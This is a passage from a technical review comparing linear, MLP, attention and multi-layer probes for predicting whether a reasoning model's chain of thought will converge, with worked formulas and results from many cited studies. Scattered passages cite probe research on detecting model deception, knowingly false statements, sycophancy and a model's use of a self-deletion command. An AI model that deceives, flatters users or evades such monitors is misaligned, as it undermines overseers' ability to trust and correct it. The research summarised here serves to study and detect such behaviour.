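| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The MLP was worse on both large sets, and its whole advantage comes from AIME 2025. The model solved 28 of those 30 problems, so the AUC is computed from only 56 pairs of one success and one failure. Random scores would have an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. The linear probe's 0.375 is within one standard deviation of 0.5, and the MLP's 0.858 is within two. Without AIME 2025, the averages would be about 0.77 for the linear probe and 0.72 for the MLP.

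The loss that the MLP is supposed to recover also varies by benchmark. Between low and high reasoning, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.731 to 0.375 on AIME 2025, which accounts for about four-fifths of the drop in the average, but rose slightly on MATH, from 0.848 to 0.855. At medium reasoning, the MLP's average AUC was 0.67, lower than the linear probe's 0.70, although one would expect the MLP to help a little there if the explanation were right.

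The same activations give a much more precise comparison on E2H-AMC, a set of contest problems with difficulty ratings based on human students' results. Here the probes predicted the model's success rate, the share of its five answers that were right. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the predicted order matches the actual order, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

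| GPT-OSS-20B setting | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium reasoning | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High reasoning | 0.40 | 0.11 |

With 2,975 test problems, a gap of 0.29 at high reasoning is far too large to be sampling noise. The linear probe also predicts the success rate less well as reasoning increases, so some information probably becomes less accessible, but the MLP's performance drops even more. Lugoloobi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the signal may be less accessible at high reasoning, not merely nonlinear.

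Both probes had only 640 training problems from this set, which may explain the MLP's collapse. With the same number of problems, the MLP predicted the human difficulty ratings with a correlation of 0.80 at high reasoning, close to the linear probe's 0.83. That was enough data for an MLP to learn a strong pattern but apparently not a weak one. This is discouraging for predicting convergence, where the known signal is weak and each fold has only 160 training runs.

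On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the MLP scored below the linear probe in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.35. The smallest gap was effectively a tie: for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model in the convergence experiment, the MLP scored 0.80 and the linear probe 0.81. For this model, a linear classifier based only on word frequencies in the problem's text scored higher than both probes, at 0.83.

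The same paper reports an AIME result for this model that may be more informative about convergence than any of the MLP comparisons. A linear probe trained on 598 older AIME problems predicted, from the prompt alone, which AIME 2025 problems the model would solve, with an AUC of 0.701. The test set again has only 30 problems, though this time with 17 successes and 13 failures, and the runs used random sampling with a much higher token limit. Still, the result suggests that a linear probe trained on more problems might do noticeably better than 0.608 without any change in architecture.

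### A small gain on medical statements

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found a modest improvement from an MLP on a different task, predicting whether a proposed answer to a medical question was correct. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. The probed models were instruction-tuned, had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and were not reasoning models.

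An MLP with 128 hidden units beat logistic regression by 0.037 AUC on average. The two probes' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 conditions (four models by four styles), with Llama-3-8B on clinical notes the only exception. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly linear and that the MLP extracts no meaningful additional information.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Both probes scored the same 100 questions, so much of the uncertainty in their AUCs is shared, and estimating the difference directly would have been more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap. In an earlier version of the evaluation, the MLP probe's average gain was 0.023, and it was positive in all four styles. The comparison also used the layer where the linear probe did best, which if anything favours the linear probe. A real gain of 0.02 or 0.03 is quite plausible.

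Some of that gain may have little to do with nonlinearity, because an MLP can beat one linear probe without finding a nonlinear pattern. The MLP's largest improvement was on clinical notes, where a difference-of-means probe, which is also linear, beat logistic regression by 0.070. This probe's weights are the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Logistic regression was trained only on textbook prose, and the weights it learned were evidently poor for clinical notes.

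### Probes on reasoning in progress

Convergence probes read activations during reasoning, so studies that probe partial reasoning match their setting better than studies that probe prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark the start of a new attempt. A separate language model extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and judged whether it was right. The probe predicted that judgement from the last layer's activation at the end of the chunk.

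Their paper describes the probe as a two-layer MLP with the formula given above, but 15 of the 24 probes they selected were linear, including all four for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For each model and dataset, they searched 216 combinations of settings, with hidden widths of 0 (a linear probe), 16 and 32. From the ten combinations with the highest validation accuracy, they kept the one with the smallest width. On AIME 2025, the linear probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B classified 78% of intermediate answers correctly.

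Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that correctness is linearly encoded. Their selection rule weakens that evidence, because it chooses a linear probe whenever one appears in the top ten, even if nine MLPs rank above it. The cases in which an MLP was chosen may be more informative. A third of the combinations were linear, so if width made no difference and the combinations ranked independently of each other, there would be less than a 2% chance of a top ten with no linear probe. This happened in 9 of 24 cases, three of them for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The combinations are not really independent, but this pattern suggests that a small hidden layer sometimes helped. The paper doesn't report how much, since it gives no scores for the linear and nonlinear probes side by side.

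A 2026 comparison on reasoning models favours MLPs more clearly. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked at whether a reasoning step matters, in the sense that the model can't reliably reach the right answer without it. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a step and over all layers, leaving one vector per step, and trained both kinds of probe on that vector. These are the accuracies for a linear probe and for an MLP with 128 hidden units, on balanced data where guessing gives 50%:

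| Model | HARP, linear | HARP, MLP | MATH-500, linear | MATH-500, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.0% | 79.2% | 78.0% | 83.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.6% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.8% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.6% | 80.3% | 74.0% | 79.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 75.0% | 80.3% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

The MLP beat the linear probe in all ten comparisons, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Increasing its depth from two layers to five didn't help, and the deeper MLP did worse than the linear probe for two of the models on MATH-500, the smaller dataset.

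Several features of the experiment probably favour the MLP. Nikankin and colleagues report each probe's best accuracy on the evaluation set during 30 rounds of training, which tends to favour probes whose accuracy fluctuates. They also split the data by step, so steps from the same chain of thought could appear in both training and evaluation, and a flexible probe can benefit from recognising the chain. Averaging over layers may itself create the need for a nonlinear probe. When the probes received the layers separately, the MLP's advantage for the 7B model on HARP shrank from 3.7 points to 2.1, and on MATH-500 the linear probe overtook the MLP, leading by 2.1 points.

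Neither study included runs that failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues discarded any that exceeded 30,000 tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues kept only runs that finished within 8,000 tokens with the right answer. Their probes therefore distinguish between states within completed runs, and an MLP's advantage there might not carry over to runs that end in a loop. Someone could keep the unfinished runs and compare linear and MLP probes for convergence. With greedy decoding, the 7B model finished 3,825 of 4,886 HARP problems, leaving more than 1,000 unfinished runs. That dataset is over twenty times as large as the one Oladri and colleagues used.

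### When the model has not yet done the computation

An MLP probe has a clear advantage when the activation contains the quantities that determine a property but the model has not yet combined them, as in the earlier example of a product that only a later layer computes. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) shows this in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series such as temperatures or electricity use. The model cuts the series into patches of 16 values, then applies a linear transformation that loses no information. At this point an MLP probe can already predict the series' volatility about as well as at any later point in the model, because it can compute the squared differences that volatility depends on. A linear probe improves only after the model's feed-forward layer, which is itself a small nonlinear network.

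*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found the opposite when it tested how well CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represents spatial relations such as one object being to the left of another. An MLP with two hidden layers raised the paper's score for spatial information in the early layers, but at the last layer the score only rose from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe on a list of the words present scored 0.359. The relation seems to have disappeared from the activation at the end of the text, in which case no probe could recover it from there. On the word lists, the MLP did worse than logistic regression.

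It is unclear which situation applies to convergence at token 150. The earliest layers are not promising despite the PatchTST result, because a language model's initial activation mainly identifies the current token and contains little about the problem. An MLP is more likely to help in the middle of the network, after the model has gathered information about the problem from earlier tokens but before it has computed anything like an estimate of success. The linear probe works best at layer 20 of 28, which may already be past that point. If so, a linear probe there would capture most of what an MLP could add.

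The number of training examples also matters. The MLP consistently beat the linear probe in the medical study, which had 800 labelled answers, and in the study of reasoning steps, which had from about two thousand to tens of thousands of labelled steps. With 458 programming problems or 640 contest problems, the MLP usually did worse than the linear probe. More data doesn't guarantee a gain, since the linear probe stayed ahead on MATH with 6,000 training problems. With the 200 runs of the convergence experiment, switching to an MLP would most likely leave the AUC unchanged or slightly lower. With several thousand runs, a reasonable guess is a gain of a few hundredths, which would still leave the AUC below 0.66.

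## Attention probes over many tokens

Oladri and colleagues suggest two nonlinear classifiers, an MLP probe and an attention probe. The MLP probe takes a single activation, while the attention probe takes activations from many tokens at the same layer and learns how much weight to give each one.

### The formula, with three tokens

Let h₁, …, h_T be the activations of one layer at tokens 1 to T. The simplest attention probe, with a single attention head, learns two vectors of 3,584 coordinates each, a query q and a value vector v, plus a constant b. It computes

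s_t = q · h_t

a_t = e^(s_t) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_T))

z = v · (a₁h₁ + … + a_T h_T) + b

The dot stands for the same weighted sum of coordinates that a linear probe uses. The query gives every token a score, and the softmax in the second line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe then applies the value vector to the weighted average of the activations, and 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) gives the probability of convergence. Training adjusts q, v and b together using only the outcomes of the runs, so nobody has to label which tokens matter.

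Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with q = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and b = 0. The first coordinate then determines how much weight each token gets, and the second is the evidence for or against convergence.

| Token | Activation | Score q · h | Weight | Value v · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.090 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, −2) | 2 | 0.665 | −2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | 1 |

The result is z = 0.090 − 1.330 + 0.245 ≈ −1.00, a 27% probability of convergence. If the query were all zeros, every attention score would be 0 and every weight 1/3, so z would be 0 and the probability 50%. This is mean pooling, a linear probe on the average activation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines it as the average of the probe's per-token scores, which gives the same number. A linear probe with the same v that reads only the last token would give 73%.

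With only one token, the softmax gives that token a weight of 1 whatever the query is, so the attention probe reduces to a linear probe. It therefore has no advantage over a linear probe at a single checkpoint and layer.

Both q · h and v · h are linear in the activation, but z is not, because the weights on the values also depend on the activations. Doubling all the activations in the example would double z for a mean-pooled or last-token probe. For the attention probe, z goes from −1.00 to −3.20, because the weight on token 2 also rises, from 0.665 to 0.867.

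When the scores differ only slightly between tokens, the formula is approximately

z ≈ average of v · h_t + covariance of q · h_t and v · h_t across tokens + b

The covariance measures whether two features tend to be high at the same tokens, which a mean-pooled probe cannot detect. An attention probe could, for example, respond to signs of uncertainty only where the model is choosing a method.

### More tokens and learned weights

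If an attention probe beats a linear probe that reads only one token, it may do so because it reads more tokens or because it has learned which ones to use. Comparing them with a mean-pooled probe can separate these explanations, because a mean-pooled probe also reads the extra tokens but weights them all equally.

| Probe | Tokens read | Weights on tokens | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 1 | none | 3,585 |
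| Linear, mean-pooled | all | equal | 3,585 |
| Attention, one head | all | learned | 7,169 |

Averaging over many tokens can help a probe, even though the model's own attention already brings information from earlier tokens into the latest activation. The activation at token 150, for example, also contains a lot about token 150 itself, such as whether it is a digit or a comma, which has little to do with convergence. Averaging cancels some of this noise.

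Averaging also dilutes any signal that only a few tokens carry. Suppose k of T tokens carry an equally strong signal and every token has independent noise of the same size. Averaging multiplies the signal by k/T and the noise by 1/√T, so the signal-to-noise ratio is k/√T times that of a single informative token. With 150 tokens, averaging beats one informative token only if at least 13 tokens carry the signal. Ideal weights would make the ratio √k times that of a single informative token, however many uninformative tokens there were. Neighbouring activations share much of their noise, so the real gains would be smaller.

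### Predicting the final answer

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports the result most favourable to attention probes. Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied how early in its chain of thought a model has effectively settled on an answer. Their main models were the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam with four options per question. After removing faulty questions, they had 5,280 left and held out 528 of them to test the probes.

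The probes predicted which option the model would eventually choose. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on responses cut off at random points, then tested it at every position. They averaged the accuracy over all positions in a response, then over all questions. These are the results for the best layer of DeepSeek-R1:

| Probe | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 32 | 87.98% |
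| Linear | 32 | 31.85% |
| Attention, trained on random labels | 25 | 28.24% |

Guessing gives between 25% and 28%, so the linear probe had learned almost nothing.

The linear probe used only one token. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, calls the baseline "single-token linear probes" in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*. Boppana and colleagues say the probe failed because one token's activation is unlikely to encode the answer consistently throughout a long response. The 56-point gap therefore combines the effects of more tokens and learned weights.

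A mean-pooled linear probe would have shown how much of the gain came from reading many tokens and how much from learning how to weight them. An accuracy near 88% would mean that the learned weights were unnecessary, and one near 32% that they were responsible for nearly all of the gain. A result in between seems likely. If the answer shows up clearly at only a few of a response's hundreds or thousands of tokens, averaging would lose much of that information.

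The scoring also puts the linear probe at a disadvantage. It has to make a prediction at every position from the current token alone, even if that token is a comma, while the attention probe can still use an informative token from much earlier. Linear probes can do well at better-chosen positions, such as the ends of chunks of reasoning, where Zhang and colleagues used them to judge intermediate answers. The attention probe also had access to the prompt, and its predictions were better than chance before the reasoning began.

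Boppana and colleagues used the random labels to check that the probe was reading out information rather than doing the task itself. But the test questions were new, so this control is as uninformative here as it would be for convergence.

The study also included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model in the convergence experiment. Its best attention probe averaged 64.46% accuracy, compared with 87.98% for the full R1, and its accuracy stayed flat for much of the reasoning before rising late. In the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the probes failed at most layers, which Boppana and colleagues suspect was a training problem. They also applied R1's probe to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. So the early signal was weaker in smaller models and on harder questions, and the convergence experiment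 used a small model on hard problems.

The probes were useful for early exit. Stopping R1 when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. But this saves computation on runs that have already settled on an answer, which is convergence in Liu and Wang's sense. A run that never settles on one might never trigger the exit.

### Comparisons that include mean pooling

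In controlled comparisons on other tasks, attention probes have a much smaller advantage over mean pooling, and sometimes none. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained last-token, mean-pooled and attention probes on the same activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, where a model's response could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on 2,984 real conversations. The last-token logistic probe had an AUC of 0.69, the mean-pooled probe 0.774 and the attention probe 0.755. Averaging over all the tokens therefore improved on using only the last one, but learning how to weight them gave no further gain. On new synthetic prompts, the mean-pooled and attention probes were practically tied, at 0.993 and 0.996. Bajwa and Poesio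 used a mean-pooled probe to choose the layer, which may have slightly favoured mean pooling.

Their results were reversed for sycophancy, in which the model repeats a user's false claim. The last-token probes did best and the mean-pooled ones did worst. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word or so. The attention probe did nearly as well as the last-token probes, and in one example it put 0.38 of its weight on the word that echoed the user's claim. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the best pooling method depends on where the evidence is in the text.

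Averaging over more tokens can make a probe worse. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), switching from the last token to an average over all tokens lowered the mean AUC over 20 domains from 0.952 to 0.853. When the average covered only the response, the AUC was 0.932. This suggests trying the average both with and without the prompt when predicting convergence.

*Attention probes*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, compares last-token, mean-pooled and attention probes on many text-classification datasets, using two Gemma models of about two billion parameters. Attention probes with a single head had mixed results against mean pooling, while those with eight heads, each with its own query and value vector, mostly did better. On one group of datasets, last-token probes generally beat mean-pooled ones. Attention probes also beat mean-pooled probes there, but were not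 clearly better than last-token probes.

That last result is possible because, as with MLPs, training doesn't necessarily find the best probe. The best possible attention probe can't be worse than the best last-token probe, because EleutherAI's version adds a learned preference for earlier or later tokens to each score, and a strong enough preference for later tokens turns it into a last-token probe. Overall, EleutherAI found that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever simple method suits the dataset, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which tokens carry the signal.

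How well the baseline is trained also matters. EleutherAI's eight-head probes beat every mean-pooled probe trained with the same optimiser, but not all of those trained with an optimiser better suited to mean pooling. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports that a mean-pooled baseline in its originally submitted version scored near chance because of 16-bit rounding. The classifier compared numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, but neighbouring 16-bit values of that size were at least 8 apart. A large advantage over mean pooling is therefore a reason to check the baseline.

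Small models may behave differently. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which trained small models on simple stories, found that mean pooling performed poorly compared with learned weights, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that attention and mean pooling were about equal at predicting from ordinary activations whether a model's response was unsafe. When they replaced each activation with its angular distances to 600 reference examples, attention did worse than mean pooling, partly because unsafe responses were rare.

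Bakker and Louizos also used a mean-pooled probe on early reasoning, a setup closer to the convergence experiment. They averaged the activations of the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicted whether the solution would be correct. With 2,000 training problems, a linear probe reached a mean AUC of 0.779 across four instruction-tuned models on a standard set of 500 competition problems. That looks much better than 0.608, but part of the score probably reflects how hard each problem was. Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.855 on similar problems from the prompt alone, though with a different model.

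### Harder questions about the chain of thought

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes on seven main classification tasks that are hard to solve by reading the chain of thought. They tested each method on data similar to its training data (in distribution) and on a harder version where the training and test data came from different sources (out of distribution). They scored each method by multiplying the share of positive cases it classified correctly by the share of negative cases it classified correctly, so random guessing gives 0.25.

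Attention probes and a classifier based on word frequencies were significantly above chance out of distribution when averaged over the seven tasks. Ivanova and colleagues warn that seven tasks are few, and the ranking changes from task to task. The linear probe was better in distribution at detecting whether a model had followed a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, at 0.66 against 0.60, but the attention probe was the best method out of distribution, at 0.67. The linear probe also scored higher at predicting whether a Gemma model would use a command to delete itself, but the probes had similar AUCs on this task, so the difference came mostly from their different cut-offs.

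Attention probes had their clearest advantage on a separate task, estimating how undecided a model was between answers partway through its reasoning. In distribution, the attention probe explained 42% of the variance, while the linear probe did worse than always predicting the average. Out of distribution, the attention probe also did worse than always predicting the average, possibly because typical levels of indecision differed between datasets.

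These results don't isolate the effect of learned weights either. Ivanova and colleagues list the last token as the linear probe's input, but they also tried different ways of aggregating tokens for it, and their attention probes could have more than one head.

One of the seven tasks is close to predicting convergence. Given part of a chain of thought by Qwen3-32B, the probe had to predict whether the model would stop thinking within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations of each test example. In positive examples, at least 45 continuations closed the thinking phase 20 to 60 tokens later, while in negative examples at least 45 were still thinking after 200 tokens. Every example ended just before the model stated an answer, so even the negatives looked as if they might be about to finish. The two classes were also balanced for length.

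All the probes had AUCs above 0.90 on this task, even when they were trained on other kinds of problems. GPT-5.2, reading the text, scored only 0.60 to 0.62 in distribution. The training set had 46,160 examples, but the test set had just 58, so an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to rank an attention probe against a linear one.

These results show that activations carry a strong signal when the end of the reasoning is near. They leave open whether a probe can detect a run that will never end, because a run that needs another 5,000 tokens and a run stuck in a loop would both count as negative.

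### What the probe would read at token 50 and token 300

At token 50, an attention probe for convergence would have 50 activations from its layer, plus those of the prompt if the researcher includes them. Reasoning models often start by restating the problem, so there would be little evidence of how the attempt is going. Training might lead the query to give more weight to tokens that state the problem's conditions or reveal its topic. Any gain over a linear probe at this stage would probably come from a better estimate of the problem's difficulty.

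By token 300, the model has usually begun to work on the problem. The informative tokens might be those where it picks a method, gets a first result or writes "wait". They appear at different positions in different runs, so a probe that always reads token 150 will usually miss them. The best argument for using an attention probe here is that it can give these tokens more weight wherever they appear. Mean pooling would give each of them a weight of only 1/300.

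Learned weights also get diluted as the text grows, though more slowly when one token scores well above the rest. Suppose one token scores 4 points higher than the others, which all score the same. Its weight is e⁴ / (e⁴ + T − 1), which is 0.53 at token 50 but only 0.15 at token 300. A probe trained at one length may therefore work badly at another. One way to deal with this is to train on responses cut off at random points, as Boppana and colleagues did.

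An attention probe with one query scores each token separately, so it can't compare two tokens to see whether the model is repeating itself. It can detect repetition only if individual activations already encode it, as they do once the model is looping. But most failing runs haven't started looping by token 300.

Trying this on the existing 200 runs would take little compute, because a single pass of the saved text through the model gives the activations at every token, without generating the text again. One layer's activations for the first 300 tokens of all 200 runs take up about 430 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The weights of the existing linear probe are unlikely to work on the new tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) found that a direction fitted at the last token did not transfer to scoring every token.

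The mean-pooled probe is the one to fit first, as it has no more weights than the linear probe that Oladri and colleagues used. In the comparisons above, switching from the last token to an average changed the AUC by between −0.10 and +0.09, so it's hard to predict whether it would help. Learned attention weights are riskier with 160 training runs per fold, because they double the number of parameters and the controlled comparisons suggest at best a small gain over a well-trained simple probe.

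## Combining several layers

Oladri and colleagues propose combining several layers because layers other than layer 20 also carried a convergence signal. This is a weak reason unless those layers carry different information.

### What the layer sweep shows

At token 150, the probe on layer 21 had an AUC of 0.606, almost the same as the 0.608 at layer 20. Scores were closer to chance in layers 0 to 3 and from layer 25 on. Oladri and colleagues trained the 28 probes separately and did not combine them.

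A close match between neighbouring layers is what one would expect from the way a transformer works, because each layer only adds an update to the activation it receives:

h⁽²¹⁾ = h⁽²⁰⁾ + u⁽²¹⁾

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The update u⁽²¹⁾ can add information from earlier tokens, so the layer 21 activation may contain information that the layer 20 activation at the same token lacks. But if the update is small compared with the total, the two activations are nearly identical, and probes trained on them with the same runs and labels will make nearly the same predictions.

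Layer 21 therefore doesn't independently confirm the result at layer 20. If the 0.608 is due to chance in these 200 problems, the same chance probably affected layer 21. The smooth rise and fall across the network is also weak evidence of a real peak, because neighbouring layers would have similar AUCs even if none carried any signal. The AUCs of about 0.54 at the first and last layers are close to what random scores could average after the max(AUC, 1 − AUC) correction.

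Other probing results leave the same ambiguity. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes on 1,194 outputs of the same distilled 7B model to classify how it continued after its written steps were perturbed. The MLP probe for whether an error propagated also performed best at layer 20, which suggests that many kinds of properties are easiest to read in this part of the network. A probe for distinguishing three kinds of continuation was between 60% and 70% accurate at all 28 layers.

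Deception gives a more extreme example. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), linear probes on four Gemma 3 models had AUCs above 0.996 at every layer beyond 30% of the network's depth. The best layer was layer 8 of 26 in the smallest model and layer 33 of 34 in the second-smallest, so its position meant very little. The paper describes the signal as spread across many layers. A probe can read it almost anywhere, but a single piece of information that enters the residual stream early and stays there would produce the same pattern.

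### Why equal AUCs can hide different information

Two probes with the same AUC may rank the runs differently. Suppose runs A and B converge, C and D don't, and three layers give these scores:

| Run | Converges? | Layer X | Layer Y | Layer Z | Average of X and Y | Average of X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
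| D | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each layer orders three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. Layers X and Y both wrongly rank C above B, so averaging them leaves the AUC at 0.75. Layer Z wrongly ranks D above A. Averaging X and Z corrects both mistakes and raises the AUC to 1.

The sweep reports only each layer's AUC, which cannot distinguish Y from Z. The correlation between two layers' scores on held-out runs would help.

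### Ways to combine layers

The most direct method is concatenation, which joins the activations into one long vector and trains a single probe on it:

z = w⁽¹⁾ · h⁽¹⁾ + … + w⁽ᴸ⁾ · h⁽ᴸ⁾ + b

Here L is the number of layers and each w⁽ˡ⁾ is a separate set of 3,584 weights. A concatenated probe can use the difference between two layers, which reflects what the layers in between added. But fitting it to all 28 layers means estimating 100,352 weights and a constant from 160 training runs.

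Oladri and colleagues tried concatenation once, joining the activation to their seven behavioural features rather than joining layers. This probe did about as well as the activation alone, and they conclude that the behavioural features add little. The features may instead be useful, but hard for the probe to pick out among 3,584 noisy inputs, which is a risk whenever a probe with many inputs is trained on a small sample.

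Averaging the scores of separate probes avoids fitting everything together:

z = (z⁽¹⁾ + … + z⁽ᴸ⁾) / L

Each z⁽ˡ⁾ comes from a probe that takes only layer l as input. The combination step has no learned parameters, so it can't overfit, but it gives good and bad layers equal weight. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Telling FIBS* to detect statements that a model knows to be false. They built two ensembles, one of linear probes and one of MLPs with 256 hidden units, on six layers spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the network's depth. In a 28-layer model, the six layers would be roughly 8, 11, 15, 18, 21 and 24.

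They left out any layer whose probe had a training loss of 0.6 or more. On balanced data, a probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of about 0.69, so this rule removes layers where the probe learned almost nothing. The rule makes sense for their training set of about 163,000 transcripts. With 160 runs, even a probe on layer 0 could probably fit the training labels almost perfectly, in which case the rule would remove no layers.

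Stacking replaces the plain average with a second classifier that learns how much to trust each layer:

z = α₁z⁽¹⁾ + … + α_L z⁽ᴸ⁾ + c

With 28 layers, this adds only 29 parameters, but the second classifier shouldn't be trained on scores that the per-layer probes gave to their own training runs. Those scores make every layer look nearly flawless, so they don't show which layers work on new problems. The usual solution is a further round of cross-validation within the 160 training runs, so that each run is scored by probes that weren't trained on it.

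Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a more general version of stacking. They extract m directions in activation space that matter for the prediction from each layer's predictor, and project that layer's activation onto them. The second-stage predictor then receives L × m numbers, where L is the number of layers. This is close to stacking when m = 1, and a larger m passes on more of what each layer contains.

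The last option treats the layers as a sequence, in the same way that an attention probe treats tokens. In the simplest version, a query q gives each layer a weight that can change from run to run:

a_l = e^(q · h⁽ˡ⁾) / (e^(q · h⁽¹⁾) + … + e^(q · h⁽ᴸ⁾))

z = v · (a₁h⁽¹⁾ + … + a_L h⁽ᴸ⁾) + b

This uses the same q and v for every layer, so it needs no more weights than an attention probe over tokens, however many layers there are. The sharing works only if a direction means roughly the same thing at different depths. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention CLAP, an earlier method that runs a small transformer over the layers at a single token. Their own largest design, the axial probe, alternates between attention over tokens and attention over layers.

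### How much averaging could add

The model behind the earlier conversion from AUC to bits also gives an idea of the possible gain. It assumes that a probe's scores for converged runs and for the others follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Their separation is

d′ = (mean for converged runs − mean for the others) / σ

The difference between the scores of a random converged run and a random non-converged run is also normally distributed, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2σ. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

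AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUC of 0.608 corresponds to d′ ≈ 0.388, which means that the two distributions overlap almost completely.

Now average the scores of L probes that are all equally good. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two of them, measured separately among converged and non-converged runs. Averaging leaves the gap between the two means unchanged, but it shrinks the variance of the scores from σ² to σ²(1 + (L − 1)ρ)/L. The separation therefore becomes

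d′ × √(L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 1, the factor is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. If ρ is 0, it is √L. Starting from an AUC of 0.608, the formula predicts:

| Layers averaged | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| 28 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.648 |
| No limit | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.651 |

The values in the table are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured, and nobody seems to have published the correlation between layers for convergence probes. In these calculations, the correlation matters far more than the number of layers. At ρ = 0.9, going from five layers to 28 adds only 0.001 to the AUC. Averaging equally good layers could reach an AUC of 0.80 only if ρ were below about 0.11, however many layers were used. Such a low correlation seems very unlikely for activations from the same residual stream at the same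 token.

One reason for some optimism about ρ is that, with so few training runs, much of the variation in a probe's scores probably comes from badly estimated weights rather than from the model. Layers that are far apart represent the runs differently, so the errors from these weights may partly cancel when the scores are averaged, even if the layers contain the same information about the outcome. More training runs or a stronger penalty on large weights would also reduce these errors, leaving less for averaging to remove.

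### Weak layers and learned weights

Layers that are far apart are also less likely to be equally good. For two probes with separations d₁ and d₂ and scores on the same scale, the average has a separation of

(d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

If the correlation between layers 20 and 27 is 0.7, averaging their scores would give an AUC of about 0.581, which is worse than layer 20 alone. In general, averaging helps only when the weaker layer is nearly as good as the stronger one. To improve on layer 20, the other layer needs an AUC above about 0.58 if their correlation is 0.5, and above about 0.603 if it is 0.9. Layer 21 exceeds both thresholds, but its correlation with layer 20 is probably so high that the gain would be tiny.

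Stacking can do better because its weights don't have to be equal, or even positive. In the example with layers 20 and 27, the best combination is layer 20's score minus 0.44 times layer 27's score, which gives an AUC of about 0.618. The subtraction helps because layer 27's score consists mostly of noise that it shares with layer 20. Both scores might, for instance, depend on which word is at token 150. Layer 27's score is then useful as a measurement of the noise, though it predicts convergence poorly by itself.

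That is the best theoretical argument for a learned second stage, but finding such weights from 160 runs is difficult. The right weight depends on the separations and the correlation, all of which are uncertain. With 28 highly correlated scores, many sets of weights fit the training runs about equally well but give different predictions on new ones. Penalizing the weights stabilizes the result by pulling it towards something simpler. For example, a penalty that shrinks the weights towards equal values pulls stacking towards the plain average.

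### Comparisons with a single layer

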